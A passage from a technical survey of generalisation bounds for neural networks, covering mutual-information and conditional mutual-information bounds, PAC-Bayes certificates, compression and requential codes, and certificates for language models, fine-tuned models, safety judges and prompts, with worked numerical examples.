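The theorem bounds the average gap, but a user has only one training set and one network. In the average, positive gaps for some training sets could cancel negative gaps for others. Xu and Raginsky avoid this cancellation by bounding the expected absolute value of the gap by √(2σ²(I(W;S) + log 2)/n). The extra log 2 barely changes the bound, which is still 0.07 with 500 nats of mutual information and 50,000 examples.

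A small average gap can also include rare runs with a very large gap. Suppose a training procedure ignores its data in 95% of runs and memorises random ten-class labels in the other 5%. The information is then 5% of 115,129 nats, or 5,756 nats, and the bound gives 0.24. The average gap is only 0.045, but the runs that memorise have a gap of 0.9.

The bound in this example is loose partly because it averages the information before taking the square root. Disintegration, a technique Hellström and colleagues describe, takes the square root separately for each value of the weights and then averages. In the example this gives 5% of 1.07, or 0.054, which is close to the true average. This is still a bound on the average, so it doesn't limit the unlucky user's gap.

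Xu and Raginsky also give a weak guarantee for most individual runs. With 500 nats of mutual information and 50,000 examples, the gap is below 0.63 in at least 95% of runs. PAC-Bayes bounds do better because they use the divergence for the actual training set. Even a perfect bound on one network's test error would cover only its average error over inputs, so it couldn't be used to determine how uncertain the answer to a particular input is (Simeone and Romano, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*).

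### Without knowing the distribution

I(W;S) depends on the unknown distribution of the data. As the previous section showed, the average of KL(Q_S‖P) over training sets is at least I(W;S) for a fixed prior P, so it can replace I(W;S) in the bound. We can compute KL(Q_S‖P) from one training set, but the bound still uses the average.

Some training procedures have a small generalisation gap whatever the data distribution. Xu and Raginsky consider the weight bottleneck with a fixed prior P, where training minimises the average training loss plus β KL(Q‖P). The best Q is the Gibbs distribution, which gives weights w probability proportional to P(w)e^{−L̂(w,S)/β}. A lower training loss makes weights more likely, and this effect weakens as β grows.

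For a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Raginsky cite an earlier result that the expected gap of this procedure is at most 1/(2βn). With β = 0.001 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.01 for any data, including data with random labels, which the procedure would fit poorly. The result shows that a penalty on weight information can guarantee a small gap by itself. However, it applies to an idealised form of training, because sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical for a large network.

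### Estimating a mean

Suppose each example is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian distribution whose mean is unknown and whose variance in each coordinate is σ². The model W is the average of n examples, and the loss is the squared distance between W and an example.

In one dimension, W has variance σ²/n around the true mean, so its expected loss on a new example is σ² + σ²/n. Its expected loss on the training examples is σ² − σ²/n, because W lies closer to them than the true mean does. The gap is therefore 2σ²/n in one dimension and 2σ²d/n in d dimensions. For 100 one-dimensional examples with variance 1, the expected loss is 1.01 on a new example and 0.99 on the training examples, a gap of 0.02.

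I(W;S) is infinite here, as for other continuous and deterministic learners. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, look at the examples one at a time instead. The correlation between W and a single example S_i is 1/√n in each coordinate, which gives

I(W;S_i) = (d/2) log(n/(n−1)).

For 100 examples in one dimension, the mutual information between W and any single example is 0.005 nats, so someone who knows only W learns almost nothing about that example. The hundred values add up to about 0.5 nats. I(W;S) is nevertheless infinite, because someone who knows W and 99 of the examples can calculate the last one exactly.

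The information about single examples is enough to bound the gap because the training loss is an average over examples. The expected gap is the average, over i, of the difference between the loss on a new example and the loss on S_i. Bu and colleagues apply the theorem to each difference as if S_i were a training set of size one:

|expected gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ √(2σ² I(W;S_i)),

where σ is again the sub-Gaussian constant of the loss. Because the examples are independent, the values I(W;S_i) add up to at most I(W;S), and it follows that this bound is never worse than the original. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) extends it to groups of m examples and proves that the bound never gets smaller as m grows, so single examples are the best choice.

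The squared loss causes a further difficulty, because its spread grows without limit as w moves away from the mean. No single σ works for every w, as step 4 requires. Bu and colleagues need a weaker condition here, on the loss when W and the example are independent draws. They get a bound of about σ²d√(2/n), where σ² is the variance of the data again. For one dimension and variance 1:

| Examples | True gap | Individual-sample bound | Ratio |
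|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.143 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0141 | 71 |

The bound is finite, but it shrinks like 1/√n while the gap shrinks like 1/n. It shrinks too slowly because it multiplies the information by the spread of the whole loss, and most of this spread comes from the example and would remain even if W were exactly the true mean. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption with a condition on how much worse W does than the best possible weights. Under this condition, the bound scales with the information rather than its square root. Since I(W;S_i) is about d/(2n), the bound then shrinks like 1/n, as the gap does.

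In another example from Bu and colleagues, the square root in the bound gives the correct rate. Each training example is a random point around the origin of a plane, and the model is the direction in which the points lie furthest on average. The distribution is the same in every direction, so any direction that stands out in the sample does so by chance. The true gap is √(π/(2n)), or 0.125 for 100 points. For large n, I(W;S_i) is about π/(4n), and the individual-sample bound equals the true gap.

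The information about one example, I(W;S_i), is also much easier to estimate than I(W;S). Bu and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier with two weights on 5,000 independent training sets. As n grew, the bound fell in much the same way as the true gap. This approach needs many new training sets and very few weights, so it wouldn't work for a large network.

Weights can be independent of each training example taken alone and still depend heavily on the training set as a whole, just as a record of whether two fair coin tosses matched carries one bit about the pair but nothing about either toss. *Generalization Bounds* reports a proof, from *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022), that information about single examples can't in general bound the average squared gap or the probability of a large gap. *On information captured by neural networks*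 (2023) also concludes that no PAC-Bayes bound based on single examples exists.

### Guessing which example the model saw

The individual-sample bound can still be infinite if the weights copy a training example. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the label is "yes" above an unknown cutoff, and the learner returns the smallest training input labelled "yes" as its cutoff W. It misclassifies a new input only if that input is the smallest "yes" among all n + 1, which has probability at most 1/(n+1). But W sometimes equals the input in S_i exactly, which would never happen if W and S_i were independent, so I(W;S_i) is infinite.

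Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, point out that revealing one training example doesn't harm generalisation, even if that example contains infinite information. They therefore measure information so that each example contributes at most one bit.

The analysis starts with n pairs of candidate examples, all from the same source. A fair coin flip U_i decides which member of pair i goes into the training set. The other member, called the ghost, is used only in the analysis, so training itself is unchanged. An observer sees the trained weights W and all 2n candidates, and tries to work out the coin flips U. The conditional mutual information, CMI = I(W;U|candidates), measures how much the weights reduce the observer's uncertainty about the flips. There are n flips, so the CMI is at most n bits, or 0.693n nats. If the weights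 reveal k training examples and nothing about the others, the CMI is k bits.

When I(W;S) is finite, the CMI equals I(W;S) minus the information that W gives about the full pool of candidates. It therefore measures only what the weights reveal about which half of the pool they were trained on, once the pool is known.

The proof repeats the five steps with the coins in place of the training set. The gap is the average over pairs of the ghost's loss minus the training example's loss. If the coins were independent of the weights, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign, so its average would be zero. For a loss between 0 and 1 the differences lie between −1 and 1, which makes σ = 1 instead of ½. The bound is

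|expected gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

At the maximum CMI, the bound is 1.18, which is vacuous. It falls below 1 when the weights reveal less than 72% of the n bits.

The change helps with the cutoff learner, whose output is always one of the 2n candidates. Steinke and Zakynthinou's theorem therefore limits its CMI to log(2n), which is 11.5 nats for n = 50,000, so the gap is at most 0.021. They also prove a sharper result, that the expected test loss is at most twice the training loss plus 3 CMI/n. The training error is zero here, so the expected test error is at most 0.0007. Its true value is at most 0.00002.

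Capping the CMI at n bits does not always give a useful bound. In the Gaussian example, an observer who knows all the candidates exactly can identify the half used for training, because only that half averages to W. The CMI is therefore n bits, the maximum, even though the generalisation gap is tiny. To avoid this, *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses only some of the coins at a time. *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error* (2020) goes further, with an observer who sees only the weights and one pair and has to guess that pair's coin. This observer can't identify the training half from its average, because the other examples in the average are unknown.

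### From weights to losses

Another approach is to show the observer less than the weights. Suppose a network that makes no errors on its training images is given a pair of images, a 3 that it trained on and an 8 that it did not, and answers "3" to both.

| What the observer sees | Name of the information | For this pair |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | CMI | every weight |
| The predictions for the candidates | functional CMI (f-CMI) | "3" and "3" |
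| The losses on the candidates | evaluated CMI | 0 and 1 |
| The difference between the two losses in each pair | loss-difference CMI | 1 |

Given the candidates, each row can be computed from the row above, so by the data processing inequality the information can't increase from one row to the next. Any of the four can be used to bound the gap, because the gap depends only on the differences in the last row.

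*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* introduced the f-CMI, which depends on a model's predictions rather than its weights. It therefore also works for methods that have no weights in the usual sense, such as ones that look up the most similar training example. It also avoids the problem from the previous section that swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Steinke and Zakynthinou defined the evaluated CMI. The loss-difference version comes from *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023). According to that paper, experiments have shown that information-theoretic bounds track the generalisation of modern networks. Estimating these measures involves only a few numbers per pair instead of millions of weights.

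The bound in the last row can be exact. Suppose the network has zero training error and a test error of 4%. In 96% of pairs both losses are zero, so their difference gives no information about the coin. In the other 4% the network gets one candidate wrong, which must be the ghost, so the observer learns the coin. The differences therefore give 0.04 bits per pair, which equals the test error. The general square-root bound gives 0.24 from the same information.

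To calculate the loss differences, a researcher needs the network's losses on examples it did not train on, and could simply measure the test error on those examples instead. The bounds near the bottom of the table are tight because they come close to restating the test error. Those near the top are looser and much harder to compute, but they connect the gap to a property of the weights, which the argument about invariance relies on.

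### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) connects the original bound to the CMI bounds. The network trains on n candidates from a pool of n + m. If m = 1, the observer has to guess which candidate was left out. An exact calculation then has to consider only n + 1 possibilities, instead of the 2ⁿ outcomes of n coin flips, but the bound can be looser. As m grows without limit, seeing the pool amounts to knowing the data distribution, and the bound becomes Xu and Raginsky's. Several known bounds are special cases. Lu and colleagues also derive new bounds that are tighter in their examples, some of them by letting the observer see only one candidate of a pair.

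*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) bounds the probability of a large gap instead of its average. It reduces the comparison between (W,S) and (W,S′) to whether the gap exceeds a threshold. The data processing inequality then limits how much the probability of exceeding the threshold can differ between the two pairs. For many divergences this gives stronger guarantees than were known before, but for the KL divergence, which underlies mutual information, it matches the best earlier result.

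Both papers still assume independent examples from a single distribution. Liu and colleagues also assume a sub-Gaussian loss, and Lu and colleagues assume a bounded loss or some other control of its tails. Hellström and colleagues cover results that relax the independence assumption, and others for new data that come from a different distribution than the training data.

Even the smallest quantity in the table can be too large to give a tight bound. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, studies a family of linear prediction problems with roughly as many dimensions as examples, or more. For any learner that is accurate on the whole family, there is a problem in which the loss differences reveal a constant fraction of a bit per pair, however large n is, while the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The differences are tiny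 but still show which candidate was in the training set, and the bound multiplies the information by their largest possible size instead of their typical size. Rescaling by the typical size gives a bound of the right order on average over the family, but Yueksel notes that the typical size alone also gives such a bound, without any information term.

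## PAC-Bayes bounds and certificates computed for real networks

The bounds in the previous section average over all possible training sets and contain a quantity that nobody can compute for a large network. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for the user's particular training set, and the user can compute every term in the bound. Researchers call the bound's value for a particular model a certificate.

### The theorem and its proof

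Choose a prior P over weights before seeing the training set S, and a failure probability δ, such as 0.05. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the n examples are independent draws from one distribution. For any distribution Q over weights, let L̂(Q) be the average training loss of weights drawn from Q, and L(Q) their average expected loss on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every Q satisfies

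d(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)]/n,

where d(a‖b) is again the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b. Since d(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², a simpler and looser version follows:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

McAllester proved the first theorem of this kind, and Langford, Seeger and Maurer later sharpened it to the form above. The proof has four steps.

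1. Let f(w) = n·d(L̂(w,S)‖L(w)), which is large if the training loss of the weights w is misleading. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the previous section, which this literature calls a change of measure, gives E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[e^f] for every Q. The last term does not depend on Q.
2. For a fixed w, the training loss is an ordinary sample average, so it rarely strays far from L(w). Maurer showed that the average of e^{f(w)} over training sets is at most 2√n. P does not depend on S, so averaging over w as well leaves the limit unchanged, and the average of E_P[e^f] over training sets is at most 2√n.
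3. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So E_P[e^f] is at most 2√n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Combining these gives E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ). Because d is convex, d(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is at most the average of d(L̂(w,S)‖L(w)) over Q. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

The theorem holds for every Q at once, so the user can choose Q after seeing the data, by any training method. It is also only slightly looser than a bound on the average gap. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 500 nats, the logarithmic term adds only 9.1 nats, and the gap is at most 0.071. With the same amount of information, Xu and Raginsky's bound for 95% of runs was 0.63.

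### The best prior, and one that gives no number

McAllester also gave a version for the average over training sets, which Achille and Soatto use to connect PAC-Bayes bounds to the weight bottleneck. For any fixed β > ½,

E[L(Q)] ≤ (E[L̂(Q)] + (β/n) E[KL(Q‖P)]) / (1 − 1/(2β)).

The average divergence is smallest when the prior P is the overall distribution of trained weights, Q̄, and it then equals I(W;S), as an earlier section showed. The right-hand side of the bound is then a constant times the weight bottleneck, with the penalty divided by n because the training loss is an average instead of a total. A training method that minimises the weight bottleneck therefore also minimises the best bound of this form. For β = 1, the bound is twice the training loss plus 2I(W;S)/n.

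Achille and Soatto get no usable numerical bound from their own model because they replace Q̄ with the log-uniform prior described earlier. That prior has infinite total probability, so step 2 of the proof fails, and the arbitrary constant in the divergence carries over to the bound.

Making the prior proper doesn't make the bound useful. If the prior allows only weights between 10⁻⁶ and 1, the constant is the 1.21 nats per weight calculated earlier. A million weights then contain 1.2 million nats even if the standard deviation of their noise is 1.3 times their mean, so the bound is vacuous for a training set of 60,000 images. Achille and colleagues point out a similar problem with a very wide Gaussian prior. Each tenfold increase in the prior's standard deviation adds about 2.3 nats per weight, without limit.

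### Turning a short code into a bound

A common way to get a small divergence is to compress the model. Suppose a code for models is fixed before seeing the data, and no codeword is the beginning of another. If each model with a B-bit codeword gets weight 2^(−B), the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior P. If Q puts all its probability on one model with a B-bit codeword, then KL(Q‖P) is at most B log 2 nats.

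This special case also has a direct proof. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality says that the test error exceeds the training error by more than ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2^(−B), so that the total over all models is at most δ. Solving for ε gives

test error ≤ training error + √((B log 2 + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is:

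| Length of the code | Added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (a model chosen before seeing the data) | 0.005 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.08 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.24 |
| 100,000 bits | 0.76 |
| 32 million bits (a million 32-bit weights) | 13.6 |

The bound is below 100% only if the code is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example, even when the training error is zero. A network with more weights than examples therefore needs either heavy compression or a Q so broad that the weights require little precision.

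### The first certificates for image classifiers

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used a broad distribution Q over the weights. They trained networks with up to millions of weights on only tens of thousands of examples from a two-class version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Langford and Caruana had tried a similar idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

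Dziugaite and Roy put a Gaussian around the weights that SGD had found, with a separate variance for each weight. They then used SGD again to adjust the means and variances to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. This amounts to searching for the largest region around the solution in which most networks still classify the training digits correctly.

Their prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, so the divergence depends on how far training moved the weights, not on their size. They had no good way to pick the prior's variance in advance, so they allowed a list of possible variances and divided the failure probability δ among them, which let them use the best one. Using the hundredth variance on the list adds only about 9.7 nats.

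The resulting bounds on test error were 16% to 22%, while the error on held-out digits was around 3%. If the training error was also near 3%, a bound of 16% corresponds to a divergence of roughly 5,000 nats. The training labels contain about 40,000 nats, so these weights can't have stored most of that information. The bounds are loose, but earlier capacity bounds for networks of this kind were above 100%.

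*PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019) and *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) developed this approach into a training method that uses a PAC-Bayes bound as its objective from the start. The 2019 experiments gave certificates close to the test error on MNIST, but early certificates on CIFAR-10 photographs were about three times the test error.

A better prior can reduce the divergence. Researchers can train the prior on part of the data and compute the certificate on the rest, which the theorem permits because the prior doesn't depend on the examples used in the bound. But if nearly all the learning happens while training the prior, the remaining examples effectively serve as a held-out test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes this criticism of certificates for tasks such as CIFAR-10.

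*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) used compression instead. ImageNet is a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) improved the results by training networks in a small random subspace of the possible weights, so that a few coordinates describe the whole network. It gives this comparison:

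| Data | Error from guessing | 2018 bound and code size | 2022 bound and code size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 46%, 6.23 KB | 11.55%, 0.38 KB |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5%, 358 KB | 94.1%, 46.3 KB |

Ordinary networks of the type used here for MNIST misclassify about 1% of new digits, and good ImageNet networks misclassify about a quarter of new photographs. The 2022 paper also obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for CIFAR-10 without training the prior on part of the data.

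The ImageNet bound barely improved, although the code became nearly eight times shorter. By the square-root formula, the shorter code reduces the penalty from 0.88 to 0.32. The smaller network therefore probably fits its training images much worse, because it stores so little about them.

### Language models

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the next token (a word or part of a word). This loss has no upper limit, so researchers mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which limits how close any token's probability can get to zero.

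The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they aren't independent examples. *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for large language models* (2024), by Lotfi and colleagues, therefore treated whole documents as the examples. Modern models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so this approach required compressing them more than a hundredfold, which made their predictions much worse. The group's *Unlocking tokens as data points for generalization bounds on larger language models* (2024) instead counted each token as an example.

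Counting tokens changes the bound's guarantee to one about the model's expected loss on each next token, given the context that preceded it in the training text. For example, if the training text contains "The train was late because of snow", the bound covers how well the model would predict other likely continuations of "The train was late because of". It doesn't directly cover sentences that begin differently.

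Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved this bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing. They used the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. Their bound on the gap, in nats per token, is

C log V + (Σ + √2)√C + quantisation gap,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and C is the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. Quantisation means storing each weight with only a few bits, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss that results.

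With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, Finzi and colleagues bound the generalisation gap at about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the expected loss is at most about 3.8 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. The true gap is far smaller than 1.8 nats. Σ and the quantisation gap shrink as models grow, but the largest term, C log V, stays the same unless larger models need fewer bits per weight.

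Quantisation takes at least one bit per weight, and in practice about four to keep most of a large model's performance. A network with a billion weights that has been trained on a few sentences differs from its random starting point by very little information, but quantising it takes as many bits as quantising a fully trained network of the same size.

### Prequential codes

Another way to describe a model is to describe its training. In prequential coding, the sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender compresses the first batch of data with the model and sends it, and then both train on that batch. They repeat this for every batch, so both end up with the same trained model. A batch X_t takes −log P_t(X_t) nats, where P_t is the model at step t, and the total code length is the area under the training loss curve.

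The code's length doesn't depend on the number of weights, but it includes every unpredictable detail of the data. On average, it equals the entropy of the data plus the sum of the divergences of P_t from the true distribution. A model trained on a billion fair coin tosses learns nothing, but its prequential code takes a billion bits. For text, even a loss of 2 nats per token amounts to 5.8 billion bits over 2 billion tokens, more than the 3.2 billion bits that 100 million 32-bit weights occupy.

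Researchers often subtract the length of the data when compressed with the final model, hoping to leave only what the model has learned. The result is an estimate and can't serve as a certificate, because no receiver could rebuild the model from a message of that length.

### Requential codes

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement to send the exact data, because the receiver only needs a model that performs as well, and training on similar data can produce one. The method uses a student model, which the sender wants to describe, and a stronger teacher model, which trains on real data and stays with the sender.

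1. The sender and receiver agree on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and the seed of a random number generator.
2. At each step, the student and the shared random numbers define a numbered list of candidate batches, drawn from the student's own distribution.
3. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate. The selection rule ensures that the chosen batch has the same distribution as a batch generated by the teacher.
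4. The sender transmits only the number of the chosen candidate. This takes about KL(Q_t‖P_t) nats on average, where Q_t is the teacher and P_t the student.
5. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both train their copies of the student on it.

This is the same trick as Havasi and colleagues' method for sending noisy weights, but applied to training batches.

Suppose the student predicts heads half the time and the teacher predicts heads 60% of the time. To choose a single toss, the sender goes through the student's candidates, accepting every heads and accepting each tails with probability 2/3, so accepted tosses are heads 60% of the time. A prequential code would take one bit per toss, but the divergence is only 0.029 bits per toss. A batch of a million tosses therefore takes about 29,000 bits plus a small overhead, instead of a million. Once the student matches the teacher, the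 message needs close to zero bits, however random the tosses are.

Sending a model this way is impractical because the number of candidates the sender must search grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore generate each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. This sum is enough for a certificate, which requires only that a short code exists, and they prove that the real code's length would be close to the sum. In one run with 100 million weights, the estimated difference fell below 1%.

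They tested the method on models with 100 million weights that trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images:

| Code | Length for 100 million weights |
|---|---|
| Prequential | more than 3.2 billion bits |
| 4-bit quantisation | 400 million bits |
| Requential | less than 400 million bits in all three datasets, and much less in two of them |

Both of the shorter codes lose information. Quantisation changes the weights, and the requential student performs slightly worse than the teacher it copies. The comparison favours quantisation because Qiu and colleagues assumed that it does no damage.

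Larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones at the same loss, partly because they learn more from each batch and so need fewer selections. Part of the advantage also comes from the extra computation the receiver does for a larger model. Averaging the predictions of several models similarly shortened the code.

### A bound that tightens with scale

The next table shows why shorter codes matter for the bound. It applies Finzi and colleagues' formula to a model with 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,257, assuming Σ = 0.1 and no quantisation gap.

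| Bits per weight | Limit on the gap, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 |

Qiu and colleagues report about one bit per weight for language models with this ratio of tokens to weights. Excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size. The bound therefore tightened with scale, and was tighter than the bound for perfect 4-bit quantisation. On text split into single characters, the bound on the generalisation gap fell to 0.26 nats per character for a model with 247 million weights.

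With the data fixed at 2 billion characters, the limit on the test loss also fell, from 1.51 to 1.38 nats, as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With quantisation, the limit gets worse as the model grows, because the length of the code is proportional to the number of weights. Whether the gap limit would go to zero for much larger models depends on the power law continuing beyond their largest models, which had about a billion weights.

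Qiu and colleagues trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell. They interpret this as the model gradually memorising its data. The code may exaggerate the effect, because it adds the divergence at every step and so never gets shorter, even if the model later forgets what it learned.

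The lengths of the codes also separate learnable patterns from noise. After one pass through 5 billion tokens, the codes were short for random strings and trivially repeating strings, longer for images and longest for text. Prequential codes, by contrast, had similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

### Certificates for fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned most of what the task requires. If the sender and receiver both have that model, the code only has to describe how fine-tuning changed it. Several groups have used this to certify models with billions of weights.

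Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied training that makes a model's answers more likely when a program finds them correct, for instance by running code the model wrote. These answers are partly random, so Zhu and colleagues had to rewrite the random choices as noise that doesn't depend on the weights. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the noise and the weights, so the usual proof applies.

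Researchers first trained a 4-billion-weight model in the ordinary way. They then trained a second copy to imitate it, changing only a few numbers per adapted part of the network and storing each number as one of five values. The second copy kept 84–97% of the first one's performance, and its code was about 15,000 times shorter.

The certificates are lower limits on accuracy for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They exceeded the original model's accuracy by 9–51% and were within 6–11% of the compressed fine-tuned model's accuracy. The datasets had between 440,000 and 2.5 million questions. Ordinary fine-tuning gave vacuous bounds, even with the low-rank method LoRA, which trains two small matrices for each large one.

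Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified models that decide whether another model's response is safe. Their most compact method changes as little as one number in each layer. For a judge with 32 layers, these numbers take 64 bits at 2 bits each, and a single shared scale takes another 16, for a total of 80 bits. Earlier methods stored a separate scale for every layer and needed 576 bits.

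On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labelled examples, this method gave certified error rates of 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Ordinary LoRA changes took 0.8 million to 28 million bits to encode and gave no certificate below 100%. The compact judges had test error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than the LoRA judges. Compression helped most with small datasets. With about a thousand examples, 2 bits per number gave the best certificates, but 4 bits were better for the larger datasets because the accuracy lost at 2 bits outweighed the benefit of a shorter code.

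PAC-Bayes bounds can also be computed for prompts. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, kept a language model's weights fixed and searched for a prompt that made it detect hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model gave the prompt after reading a short description of the task. The short prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a certified error of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. A much longer prompt that they chose for accuracy alone had a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound of 163%.

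### Comparison with a held-out test set

If the aim is only to know how well a model works, a held-out test set is usually better than a certificate. A model fixed before the test examples are drawn has a code of zero bits, so with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 test examples the square-root formula adds only 0.012 to the measured error. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) concede this for their own certificate, based on the number of distinct features active inside a model, but argue that a test set doesn't reveal which property of the model makes it generalise.

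Lamb and colleagues add that labelled safety data are scarce and that a certificate lets every example be used for training. This advantage may be small for very short codes. For their smallest dataset, with 792 examples, an 80-bit change adds about 0.19 by the square-root formula. Training on half the examples and testing on the other half would add only 0.06, and a judge with so few adjustable numbers may not need all 792 for training. Their bound is tighter than this formula, so the real difference between the two methods may be smaller.

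### What the certificates cover

A certificate applies to the model with the short code, which may not be the one people use. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds cover a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. A requential certificate covers the student, not the teacher. For image classifiers, the compressed network can be much worse than the original. Lamb and colleagues propose deploying the compressed judge itself, which avoids this problem but lowers accuracy by a few percentage points.

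All these guarantees also assume that new data come from the same distribution as the examples used for certification. For a safety judge, that distribution includes the model whose responses it checks, so the certificate no longer applies if that model or its instructions change. Zhu and colleagues' bounds do not apply to a different kind of question unless someone collects labelled examples of it.

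The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues can still pick the best of several compression settings after seeing these examples if they add enough bits to the code to record the choice, such as one bit for two settings. The choice of starting model is harder to account for, because if the original language model was trained on these examples, the prior depends on them and the proof no longer holds. This dependence cannot be detected from the code length, and examples in public benchmarks are often on the web pages that language models train on.

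## The trade-off between fitting the data and storing it

A short code for the weights is of little use if the model fits its training data badly. But a network can also lower its training loss by storing labels, as an earlier section showed, so a good fit doesn't always mean the network has learned. The exact formula for this effect predicts how large a penalty on weight information is needed to stop the network from storing labels.

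### Four parts of the training loss

Let Xⁿ and Yⁿ be the inputs and labels of the n training examples, and let θ be the unknown settings of the process that generates the data, as before. The split of the expected cross-entropy that Achille and Soatto prove, summed over the training set, is then

H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ,θ) + I(θ;Yⁿ|Xⁿ,W) + E[KL(p‖q)] − I(Yⁿ;W|Xⁿ,θ).

Here q is the network's prediction of the labels, and p is the best prediction anyone could make from the same weights and inputs. The four parts have names:

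- **Intrinsic error**, H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ,θ), is the unavoidable uncertainty of the labels.
- **Sufficiency**, I(θ;Yⁿ|Xⁿ,W), is the relevant information about the process that the weights have missed. It is at most H(θ) in total, so its share per example shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.
- **Efficiency**, E[KL(p‖q)], is the loss from failing to use what the weights contain.
- **Overfitting**, I(Yⁿ;W|Xⁿ,θ), is what the weights have memorised about these particular labels.

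The proof only rearranges entropies. The cross-entropy equals H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ,W) plus the efficiency term. Conditioning on θ as well reduces H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ,W) by the sufficiency term, to H(Yⁿ|Xⁿ,W,θ), which equals the intrinsic error minus the overfitting term.

For example, suppose that there are ten classes, that the process is fixed (which makes the sufficiency term zero), and that 10% of the labels are wrong, with the wrong class picked at random. These are the terms for three networks, in nats per example:

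| Network | Intrinsic error | Efficiency | Overfitting | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten classes equal probability | 0.545 | 1.758 | 0 | 2.303 |
| Has learned the rule and the error rate | 0.545 | 0 | 0 | 0.545 |
| Has learned the rule and stored every wrong label | 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 | 0 |

The last network has the lowest training loss, but it can't do better than the second one on new examples. Minimising the training loss alone therefore leads to memorisation whenever the network has enough capacity.

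### The weight bottleneck as a remedy

The obvious fix is to add the overfitting term back to the loss, but Achille and Soatto point out that computing it is at least as hard as fitting the model. They use an upper bound instead:

I(Yⁿ;W|Xⁿ,θ) ≤ I(S;W|θ) ≤ I(W;S).

The first inequality holds because S includes the inputs as well as the labels. The second holds because I(W;S) also includes the information about the process, I(W;θ). Penalising I(W;S) therefore discourages learning the process as well as memorising labels. But the information about the process can't exceed H(θ), while the information needed to memorise labels grows in proportion to n. The weight bottleneck minimises training loss + β I(W;S), where β can be set high enough to discourage memorising but low enough to allow learning the process.

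With a fixed prior P in place of the average Q̄, the best Q is the Gibbs distribution mentioned earlier. To prove this, let L_S(w) be the total training loss and write the distribution as

G(w) = P(w) e^{−L_S(w)/β} / Z,

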